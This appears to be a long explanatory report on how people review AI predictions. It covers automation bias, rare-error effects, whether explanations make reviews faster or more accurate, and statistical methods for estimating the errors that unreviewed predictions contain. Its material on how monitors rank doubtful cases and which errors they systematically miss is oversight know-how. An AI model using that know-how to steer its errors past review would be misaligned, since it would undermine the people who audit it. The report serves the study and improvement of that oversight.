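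Both experiments compared doctors who received wrong advice with doctors who received right advice, so part of the gap exists because the right advice helped. Neither measured how much worse doctors did with wrong advice than they would have done with no advice.

In a simulation closer to everyday review, 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study by Biro and colleagues (2025), reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one doctor addressed the errors in all four, yet 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

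*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did something like their normal work. The nurses' pilot cites a study of 223 dermatologists who mostly relied on their own judgement.

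The type of error and the reviewer's attitude to AI both affect whether the reviewer catches it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference.

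Beck and colleagues also required some workers to type in a replacement whenever they rejected a figure. These workers made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they wrongly changed fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). Making corrections more work is therefore most harmful where missing an error is much worse than changing a correct figure.

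### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal, without any AI. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, even though they knew the proportion in advance. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

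Targeted review might therefore raise the detection rate as well as error recall. In the running example, errors make up 4% of a random tenth of cases and 14% of the targeted tenth. The same effect could explain some of AutoPap's advantage over routine rescreening.

Reviewers' attention can fade quickly between errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved the defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These samples are small. Participants were also often highly confident after missing a defect, so asking reviewers how sure they are may not reveal what they missed.

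A queue can also contain too much of one kind of case. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained deferral systems to sort galaxies into two shapes. When one shape was rare in the training data, two of the three systems filled about 90% of the queue with it. The researchers then gave 226 people 150 deferred images each, in queues with different mixes of the two shapes. People with a heavily skewed queue were less accurate on the shape that dominated it, which is the opposite of the prevalence effect. They probably expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers.

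### Telling reviewers that a case looks doubtful

A warning on doubtful cases could counter both automation bias and fading attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from 2026, tested this with 72 physicians with AI training. All could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases, and the advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

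The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell how much the traffic light's case-by-case warnings contributed. A green light could also make a reviewer less careful when the monitor makes the same error as the model, as the head-scan networks sometimes did.

### Deciding before seeing the prediction

A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the model's answer can compare the two. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays on their own, then saw the AI's decision and a heat map. Correct AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used the same order in an identification task. Members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of cases, and West Point cadets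 did so in 3.9%.

These losses are far smaller than those of the radiologists who saw the suggestion with the mammogram. But the tasks and readers differed, and neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. A full blind review also takes as long as doing the work without the model.

Cytology laboratories in Canada and the UK use a quicker version called *rapid prescreening*. One person looks at a smear for 45 to 90 seconds, then someone else screens it fully without knowing the first result. If they disagree, the first person looks again, and a pathologist settles any disagreement that remains. The laboratory also checks how many of the abnormal smears found by the full screen were caught by the quick look. If the quick look caught half of them, the laboratory estimates that full screening missed twice as many abnormal smears as the quick look exposed.

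*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* reports that, with this correction, one Montreal laboratory estimated that its staff caught 85% to 88% of abnormal smears. Estimates for individuals ranged from 64% to 100%. The true figures may be lower, because smears that the full screener misses are probably harder for the quick reader too.

### Planted errors and second reviewers

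Planting known errors in the queue makes errors less rare and lets you measure how many the reviewers catch. Epping and colleagues tried something similar on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. They mixed test images with known answers into a set of unlabelled cell images, about 20% of which showed cancerous cells, and gave people feedback on the test images. People missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images when half of the test images were cancerous than when 20% were. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

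At $5 a review, adding 50 planted errors to a queue of 1,000 costs $250, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. In the clinical-notes study, an AI judge scored a faulty note below its correct version about 94% of the time when the researchers had constructed the error, but 83% of the time when physicians had curated it.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on the rule for combining the two verdicts. If two people each catch 44% of errors independently and one objection is enough to flag a case, together they catch 69%, but a 10% false-alarm rate rises to 19%. A majority vote of three such people would catch only 41%, because each of them misses more than half. Epping and colleagues found the same effect in real judgements: at 10% prevalence, a majority of seven students missed more cancerous cells than the average student did.

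Real reviewers can also all miss the same error. One of the teaching videos put DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI judge flagged the error, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct in their blind ratings.

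## Do explanations make each review quicker or better?

Reviewers miss errors partly because checking a prediction properly takes time. An explanation that shows some of the evidence behind the prediction might help them finish sooner or catch more errors. Whether it does depends on what it lets them check.

### Four things to show a reviewer

| What the reviewer sees | Example | What the reviewer can check with it |
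|---|---|---|
| Highlighted input | A heatmap on a scan, or marked words in a text | Whether the model relied on a relevant part of the input |
| Similar past cases | Earlier scans with confirmed diagnoses | Whether the new case resembles them, and what the answer was then |
| The rule of a readable model | A house-price formula that adds $350,000 per bathroom | The arithmetic, and whether the rule makes sense for this case |
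| A reason for the flag | "This patient is much older than the training patients" | Whether the oddity is real or, say, a typing mistake |

Explanations mostly give evidence about how the model reached its answer. The reviewer needs to know whether the answer is right, which is often a separate question.

### Checking an answer or working it out again

Suppose an AI picks one of four exits from a maze and draws a route to it. A person can check the route by following it and seeing whether it crosses a wall. Without the route, the person would have to solve the maze to check the exit.

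Suppose a program reports a bleed on a head scan and a heatmap highlights one bright patch. The heatmap saves the radiologist some searching, but they still have to decide whether the patch is blood, which is most of the task. If the program reports no bleed, the heatmap has no patch to highlight, and the radiologist has to search the whole scan as before.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help with individual decisions only as far as they let a person verify the answer, and that their format matters less. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify where Einstein was born. But when a model calls a film review positive and highlights the praise in its opening lines, the highlights look convincing even if the review ends by calling the film terrible.

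A heatmap can still expose a blatant mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. But when a model is wrong for a plausible reason, the explanation makes the error harder to spot. And if a correct prediction rests on a bad reason, the reviewer has to assess the case from scratch and saves no time.

Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either could alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did so with or without explanations. Such a clean split is suspect because Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known, and whether an explanation allows verification is partly a matter of opinion. Doing better than both the person and the AI is also a demanding standard, and an explanation that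 doesn't meet it could still save time.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues assume that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. An explanation should therefore lead people to accept fewer wrong answers only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task themselves. They tested this prediction using mazes with 731 online participants.

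The AI picked the right exit 80% of the time. Showing people its route made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, which they could solve fairly easily. In the largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, because they took too much effort to follow. When the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced wrong acceptances.

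The maze task favored explanations. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route visibly crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the line would find the error. Few real explanations guarantee that a reviewer who checks them will find the AI's mistakes.

### Early experiments

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019) reported in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* that explanations could more than double "audit productivity". Online workers sorted book descriptions into nine categories and judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some saw plain text, while others saw the three words that mattered most to a model's prediction. None of the workers saw the prediction.

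The table compares plain text with the better of the two highlighting methods.

| | Books | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.7% → 65.9% | 78.0% → 84.5% |
| Seconds per item | 8.67 → 8.12 | 8.91 → 6.66 |
| Information about the true label, bits per second | 0.165 → 0.197 (+19%) | 0.028 → 0.060 (+113%) |
| Correct labels per hour (calculated from the first two rows) | +14% | +45% |

The 113% is high because of how information is measured. On a yes-or-no task, guessing gives 50% accuracy and no information, so a modest gain in accuracy from a low starting point produces a large percentage gain in information. The 45% is the more relevant figure for an organisation paying for labels.

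The experiment also did not test whether people can find a model's errors. Even with highlights, the workers were slightly less accurate on film reviews than the model, which was about 87% accurate on its own test set. Their answers carried more information about the model's predictions than about the correct labels, so the workers were probably copying some of its mistakes.

Experiments on readable models had a more discouraging result. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 online participants across four experiments to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone in a given experiment saw the same apartments and, with minor exceptions, the same predictions, but only some participants saw the model's formula.

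The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout.

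Two later experiments fit that explanation. When people estimated every price before they saw the model, seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the last experiment, some people saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. This short message about the input was more useful than the model's full formula. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, and a deployed system would have to detect them.

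### Experts doing their own jobs

Fraud analysts' work is closer to targeted review. At one online retailer, a model approves low-risk card payments, rejects high-risk ones and sends the rest to an analyst. Researchers had concluded from an earlier experiment there that explanations made analysts more accurate. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*.

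In the first experiment, half the payments were fraudulent and every mistake counted equally. In the second, 15% were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue, and mistakes were weighted by the money they cost. Analysts could also pass a case to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues added groups that saw random or irrelevant explanations. They found no evidence that three popular explanation methods added anything to the model's score. Only a few analysts took part, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

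*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that some explanations made social media moderators slightly faster. In the study, 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts. Showing them the general policy rule that a post seemed to break saved no time. Marking the exact words and labelling their role, such as the target of an insult, saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, with no significant change in accuracy. On a $5 review, a 7.4% saving would be 37 cents, which would lower the break-even error probability from 3.1% to 2.9%. People wrote the explanations, and only a tenth of those for rule-breaking posts were deliberately wrong. The best available model for producing such explanations was much less reliable.

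### Quotes from a court file

The strongest recent result comes from debt cases. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the debt collector by default, after checking that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court staff spend about four minutes on each case, which averages 55 pages.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a system that marks whether each requirement is met and quotes the lines it relied on. Software first discards any quote it cannot find in the file. The reviewer can then open the page and see each remaining quote in place.

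In a randomised experiment, 66 law students checked debt collectors' filings with or without AI help. Those with help were 25.9% faster per requirement, and their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher. This was only partly an audit of a model's predictions, because the students with help had to check the filings as well as decide whether to accept the AI's answers.

The published rates imply the following totals over seven requirements and 204 case reviews in each group.

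| | Without AI | With AI and quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Valid requirements wrongly rejected | about 140 | about 75 |

Most of the accuracy gain came from fewer false objections. Six of the eight extra defects that students found with AI help concerned the requirement that the collector not ask for more money than the original complaint did. For the debtor's address, students with AI help found one fewer defect.

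The time savings fit the verification argument. They were largest, at 30% to 34%, for requirements where a student otherwise had to search many pages for a date, a balance, an address or a signed declaration. With a quote, the student can check that detail quickly instead of searching for it.

The experiment can't show how much the quotes contributed, because no group saw the AI's answers without them. The AI alone was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement, so students could have improved by just agreeing with it. Students with AI help caught most of its mistakes but appeared to accept some they would have avoided on their own. A genuine quote can also be incomplete if a page that the system didn't retrieve contains a contradictory date.

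### Faster, or more careful?

Other recent experiments rarely found a gain in both speed and accuracy. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied eight professionals who mark brief disturbances in overnight sleep recordings. Some used an AI from the start, and others marked a recording themselves before checking their work against the AI's. In that later check, a transparent version of the AI improved their scores for finding individual disturbances by a median of about 30% compared with a version that gave only its answers. Using the transparent version and checking afterwards each took extra time. The transparent version also displayed confidence scores, which may have been more useful than its heatmaps. The researchers scored everyone against the clinical standard used to train the AI.

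*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compares two ways of helping people report illegal online content. People decided faster with conventional explanations, but AI errors reduced their accuracy less with "evaluative" support, which typically sets out evidence for and against several options.

Explanations can also change how often people agree with an AI without changing how long reviews take. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), agreement with the AI, which is good only when the AI is right, ranged from 67% to 89% across three explanation formats. Average review times ranged only from 148 to 166 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

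Many people barely look at explanations. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) made a choice, saw an AI suggestion with an explanation, and then chose again. Some spent only a few seconds on the explanation and missed an attention test hidden in it. People took about 46% less time over the decision when the AI agreed with their first choice, so an error shared by the person and the AI gets the least scrutiny.

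In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model reviewed drafts that contained a wrong figure. It corrected the figure in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a source line that exposed the error. It left the error in place in 16 other reviews, and had not looked at such a line in any of them. People may behave differently, but an explanation could also cause them to miss errors if it reassures them enough that they skip the source.

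### When a quicker review loses money

Suppose an explanation cuts the cost of a review from $5 to $2.50, and an uncaught error costs $200. If reviewers still catch 80% of errors, the break-even probability falls from 3.1% to 1.6%. If they catch only 60%, it falls to 2.1%.

So even at 60%, more predictions are worth checking than before, but the organisation may not be better off. The table uses the earlier queue of 1,000 predictions, which contains 140 errors. In the last row, reviewers use the time they save to check the next 1,000 predictions on the ranked list, which contain 60 more errors.

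| Review | Errors corrected | Net saving |
|---|---|---|
| $5, catches 80% | 112 | $17,400 |
| $2.50, catches 80% | 112 | $19,900 |
| $2.50, catches 60% | 84 | $14,300 |
| $2.50, catches 60%, twice as many cases | 120 | $19,000 |

On the same queue, the quicker, less careful review saves $2,500 in labour but misses 28 more errors, which cost $5,600. The explanation loses money if detection falls below about 71%. In a random queue of the same size, with only 40 errors, it loses money only if detection falls below 49%. Careless reviewing therefore does more damage when the ranking is good, because the queue contains more errors to miss.

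The last row makes up the loss only because the second thousand predictions still contain many errors. An organisation that tests an explanation tool should therefore measure error detection as well as speed, and decide in advance what reviewers will do with the time they save.

### Explaining the flag

The message about bedrooms and bathrooms explained why a case needed attention, not how the model had reached its answer. Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues (2025), in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, built a system called SafetyCage around a similar idea. When a monitor flags a prediction, the system offers the reviewer possible reasons. The researchers demonstrate three:

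- **Similar past errors.** A model read a handwritten 9 as a 5. SafetyCage found the five most similar training images that the model had also misread as a 5.
- **Unusual input.** A model made a wrong prediction about a patient's heart disease. SafetyCage showed that the patient's age was extreme compared with the rest of the data.
- **Rewording.** A model called a hostile film review positive. SafetyCage generated ten paraphrases, and the model called seven of them negative.

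The second kind comes closest to the drawn maze, because a reviewer can check the patient's age against the record in seconds. The first is riskier because it retrieves only past errors. The reviewer doesn't see similar images that the model correctly read as a 5, and so may reject a correct prediction. The third depends on paraphrases that keep the meaning, but the published example leaves out much of the original review.

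These explanations are also guesses about the cause, made after the flag, and don't show how the monitor arrived at its score. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) explains a model's decision more directly. For linear models that can decline to answer, it looks for the smallest explanation of a refusal.

SafetyCage's monitors were only moderately good. Johnsen and colleagues measured Matthews correlation coefficients of 0.38 to 0.48 on the three tasks, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. When many flags are false alarms, persuasive explanations could lead reviewers to reject correct answers. The researchers present their cases as illustrations and did not test whether reviewers worked faster or caught more errors.

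Explanations can also help select cases. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) proposes sending a case to a person when the model's explanation for it is poor. This keeps reviewers from relying on a bad explanation but doesn't shorten the review.

### Fewer questions to the model

One theoretical result seems to show that audits could take far less work. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who cannot see inside a model but can send it inputs and receive its outputs. The auditor wants to know whether the model uses a particular feature, such as a loan applicant's postcode.

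Without explanations, the auditor can give the model pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode and check whether its decision ever changes. If it changes for at least 1% of pairs, testing about 300 random pairs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one change.

If each answer comes with a *counterfactual*, the nearest possible input that would get the opposite answer, one query is enough to tell whether a linear model uses postcode. A linear model adds up weighted features, so the smallest change that reverses its answer alters each feature in proportion to its weight. The counterfactual therefore has a different postcode exactly when the weight on postcode is not zero.

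Other explanations help less. An *anchor* describes a region around the input where the model's answer stays the same. In the worst case, anchors don't reduce the number of queries, although they reduced it considerably in experiments. For decision trees, the explanation is the path that led to the answer, and the number of queries can grow with the size of the tree. All of this assumes that the model's owner gives honest answers and explanations.

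The savings are in queries to the model, which usually take little compute, not in expert checks of single cases. A lender could prove that its model ignores postcode and still not know which applicants' predictions are wrong. The result could help indirectly, though. If an auditor found that an X-ray model responds to pen marks, the hospital could review X-rays with pen marks first.

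## How can anyone know what escaped review?

Better rankings and explanations help only with the predictions that reach a reviewer. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions, and reviewers check the 800 that a monitor ranks as most doubtful and find 128 errors. The other 9,200 predictions go out unchecked, and the organisation wants to know how many of them are wrong.

### Why flagged cases give the wrong error rate

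Reviewers found errors in 16% of the predictions they checked. Applying that rate to all 10,000 predictions gives an estimate of 1,600 errors, which is far too high if the monitor works. Counting only the 128 known errors gives a rate of 1.3%, which assumes that every unchecked prediction is right.

Based on the review results alone, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.3%, if all 9,200 unchecked predictions are right, to 93.3%, if they are all wrong. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) derive this range in general form in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. To narrow the range, an auditor has to choose some cases to review at random.

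Trends in the number of errors found can mislead too. If reviewers find 90 errors next month instead of 128, the model may have improved, or it may have started making a kind of mistake that the monitor ranks low.

### Training a monitor on reviewed cases

Reviewed predictions come with correct answers, so they can be used to train the next monitor, but that monitor may miss the same errors as the first. Suppose the first monitor ranks blurred scans as most doubtful. Reviewers find errors in blurred scans, and the next monitor learns that blur predicts errors. If the model also misreads sharp scans of children, those scans stay at the bottom of the list, so reviewers never open them and they never enter the training data. Testing the new monitor on reviewed cases would not reveal the problem, because the same scans are missing from the test.

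The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), avoids this problem when it audits people's tax returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes its two separate programmes. One draws about 15,000 returns a year at random within groups based on income and tax credits, and examines them almost line by line. The other audits returns that look suspicious, partly based on a risk score. The agency uses only the random audits to train the risk model and to estimate how much tax people fail to report.

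Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, measured the effect of learning only from top-ranked cases in a related setting, where a model predicts which of many candidate designs is best. In one simulated task, the model needed 600 labels to pass a reliability check when the labels were chosen at random, and 1,800 when they came from the candidates it already ranked highest.

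### Weighting each error by its chance of selection

The remedy is to review some of the unflagged predictions at random. Suppose reviewers check 200 of the 9,200 and find 6 errors. Each of those predictions had a 1 in 46 chance of selection, so each error found there stands for 46. In general,

estimated errors = sum, over the errors found, of 1 ÷ chance of selection

| | Predictions | Reviewed | Errors found | Each counts as | Estimated errors |
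|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 800 | 800 | 128 | 1 | 128 |
| The rest | 9,200 | 200 | 6 | 46 | 276 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 134 | | 404 |

This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It is right on average because a wrong prediction with a 1 in 46 chance of selection adds 46 to the total if selected and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1.

The estimate of 404 errors is rough, with a standard error of about 9,200 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 200), or 110 after a small adjustment for sampling without replacement. All of that uncertainty comes from the random sample, where one more error would have raised the estimate by 46. An exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate among the rest runs from 1.1% to 6.4%, which puts the total between about 230 and 720.

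Error recall is just as uncertain. The queue caught 128 of an estimated 404 errors, or 32%, but anything from 18% to 56% would fit the data.

The formula works only if every prediction has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If staff remove "obviously fine" cases from the random list to save time, those cases have no chance of selection, and no weighting can account for the errors among them.

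### Catching errors or measuring them

Reviewing the random sample finds fewer errors than reviewing the top-ranked predictions. The table compares ways to divide 1,000 reviews between the two for a model with exactly 400 errors. It assumes that the top 500 predictions contain 100 of those errors, the top 800 contain 128 and the top 1,000 contain 140.

| Top-ranked cases reviewed | Random cases from the rest | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
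|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 140 | no estimate possible |
| 800 | 200 | 134 | 110 |
| 500 | 500 | 116 | 72 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 40 | 59 |

The first 200 random reviews cost only about $1,000, because about six fewer errors reach a reviewer and each was valued earlier at $160. The next 300 cost about $2,900, because another 18 errors go unreviewed, and they reduce the standard error by only a third.

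Whether the extra precision is worth paying for depends on how the organisation will use the estimate. For example, it might be deciding whether to review all the remaining predictions. At $5 a review, reviewing them all would lose about $30,000 if their error rate is 1.1% and gain about $48,000 if it is 6.4%, so a larger sample first would be sensible. An organisation that can wait could instead draw 200 random cases from each new batch. After four batches, the standard error of the average would be half as large, as long as the error rate stayed the same.

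If measurement were the only goal, the best split would be about 160 reviews drawn at random from the top 800 and 840 from the rest. The standard error would be 56, only slightly below the 59 from ignoring the ranking. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similarly small gain in simulated audits of AI agents, where uniform random checks gave a variance only 7.7% above that of the best possible allocation.

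One set of reviews can serve both purposes. Henderson and colleagues tested this on IRS data, treating the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted adjustments raised a lot of revenue but gave badly biased estimates of misreporting. Selecting even a small share of the audits at random greatly reduced the bias, but was not guaranteed to remove it.

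Their own method audits some of the top-ranked returns for certain, sorts returns into bins by predicted risk, and draws the remaining audits more often from the riskier bins. Since every return has a known chance of selection, the weighting formula removes the bias. The method recovered about as much money as the others, but its estimates varied more. If a return has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, an error found in it counts as 1,000 errors, so it helps to set a minimum chance of selection for every bin.

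### When the sample contains no errors

If reviewers check 300 random predictions and find no errors, the weighted estimate is zero, but the true rate may not be. The *rule of three* gives an upper limit:

95% upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of checks

After 300 clean checks the limit is about 1%, as in the earlier example of 300 correct predictions above a confidence threshold. The 3 in the rule comes from solving (1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate, where n is the number of checks. One error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the limit after 300 clean checks rises to 1.25%.

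A limit of 1% still allows up to 92 errors among 9,200 predictions. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 checks that find no errors, which cost $15,000 at $5 each, and 0.01% takes 30,000. Small samples are also poor at detecting change when errors are this rare. If the true rate is 0.1%, a monthly sample of 300 will contain no errors about three times in four, so several months without errors are weak evidence that the model has improved.

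*Governance by Evidence* (Veskoukis and Kalles, 2025) used AI to screen 19,405 records for papers about decision trees. To estimate what the AI missed, a person judged a random 1,000 of the records without seeing its labels. The AI had wrongly rejected an estimated 96 relevant papers, or 0.85% of its rejections. But each record in the sample stands for about 19, so that estimate is based on about five papers, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%.

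A later step in the same study shows why the rejected papers need checking. The AI judged whether each abstract named the inputs to a decision tree. According to the weighted audit, it accepted 494 papers, 119 of them wrongly, and wrongly rejected another 140, so the correct total was about 515. The study corrects its final counts for wrongly accepted items but not for missed ones. Applied to this step alone, that correction would lower the count from 494 to 376, further from the correct total.

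### Adding model scores to a small human sample

A monitor's scores exist for every prediction, while human checks exist for only a few. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two:

estimated error rate = average score over all cases + average of (human result − score) over the checked cases

Suppose the monitor gives the 9,200 unflagged predictions an average error probability of 2.5%. Its average for the random sample of 200 that reviewers checked is 2.2%, but 3.0% of the sample are wrong. The monitor's scores for the sample are 0.8 percentage points too low on average, so the estimate for all 9,200 is 2.5% + 0.8%, or 3.3%. This is higher than the 3.0% from human checks alone because the sample happened to contain cases that the monitor scored as slightly safer than average.

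The second term corrects the bias in the scores, so a poor monitor can make the estimate less precise but not wrong on average. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, multiply the scores by an adjustable coefficient. With the best coefficient, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the estimate from human checks and the correction based on scores. A correlation of 0.7 reduces the variance by 49%, nearly as much as doubling the number of human checks would. A correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%, equivalent to adding about 20 checks to 200. The correlation may well be low among unflagged predictions, because the monitor has already moved the most suspicious cases into the queue.

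Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also choose which cases people check, following *active statistical inference*, which Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès described in 2024. People are more likely to check cases where the score is likely to be far from the truth, and weighting the checked cases to account for their chance of selection keeps the estimate unbiased. The researchers mix in some uniform sampling so that every case has some chance of being checked. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to several models with different prices, choosing which to run on each case within a single budget.

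A simpler method is to have a model fill in the answers nobody checked, then calculate the error rate as if those answers were correct. This can work when there are very few human checks and the model is accurate, but any bias in the model's answers directly biases the estimate.

### How many human checks do the scores save?

Choi and colleagues tested two ways of needing fewer human labels, using questions with known answers so they could compare each estimate with the truth. The main test used 8,000 multiple-choice text questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

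In the first test, the researchers grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence, drew random answers from each group and weighted the results by group size. The confidence figures only decide the groups, so they don't need to be accurate. The researchers repeated each audit 5,000 times at each of five budgets. GPT-5.5's true accuracy was 80.5%, and the estimates showed almost no bias.

The error depended heavily on how the labels were divided among the groups. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number and 2.46 when larger groups got more. The best possible split, which requires knowing the answers in advance, gave 2.41. The study did not include plain random sampling, but the standard formula gives it an error of about 2.8 points. Random sampling would therefore need about 250 labels to match the 200 that favored larger groups,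 but only about 75 to match the 200 divided equally. Most answers fell into one or two confidence groups, so an equal split put most of the labels in groups that hardly affect the total.

The second approach has another model judge every answer and uses human labels to measure how often that judge is wrong:

true accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

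If a judge accepts 95% of right answers, 40% of wrong answers and 85% of answers overall, the model's accuracy is (0.85 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40), or about 82%. The smaller the denominator, which is the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, the more any error in the measured rates distorts the result.

Eight models judged one another, which made 56 pairs. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed for a given precision in only 6 of them. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, needed 31% fewer labels than plain random checks. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as using no judge. On a second benchmark, with 1,000 questions about images, no pair reduced the number of labels needed.

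Even these savings are optimistic, because the calculation assumes unlimited judgements and ignores the work of finding enough wrong answers to label. At $5 per human label, five of the six pairs would save money after including the cost of running the judge. If the judge is weak, prediction-powered inference is the safer method, because a coefficient near zero leaves the estimate from human checks almost unchanged.

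### Audits that can stop at any time

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the auditor fixed the number of checks in advance. If an auditor recalculates the error rate after every check and stops when it looks low enough, the audit will sometimes end on a chance run of correct predictions. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who keeps recalculating an ordinary significance test is certain to reject a true claim eventually.

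*Anytime-valid* methods remove this problem. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues explain them in terms of betting in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. Suppose an auditor wants to disprove the claim that at least 5% of predictions are wrong. The auditor starts with $1 and bets on each random check, multiplying the money by 0.99 ÷ 0.95 if the prediction is right and by 0.01 ÷ 0.05 if it is wrong. If the claim is true, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as the money reaches $20 and reject the claim with 95% confidence.

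With no errors, this takes 73 checks, and each error adds about 39 more. An audit with a fixed size would need only 59 clean checks. The extra 14 are needed because this audit can stop at any point. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* also found wider intervals with this kind of method. Its guarantee covers a single agent and holds only until that agent is updated.

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, estimate an error rate this way. They tested their method on 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya, which help determine payments for conservation. The method groups records by label and camera station and predicts each group's error rate, e. It then draws most checks in proportion to

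number of unchecked records × √(e × (1 − e))

This favours groups where the outcome is hard to predict, not necessarily those with the most errors. If nearly every label in a group is wrong, a few checks are enough to show it. The method allocates its remaining checks by group size alone.

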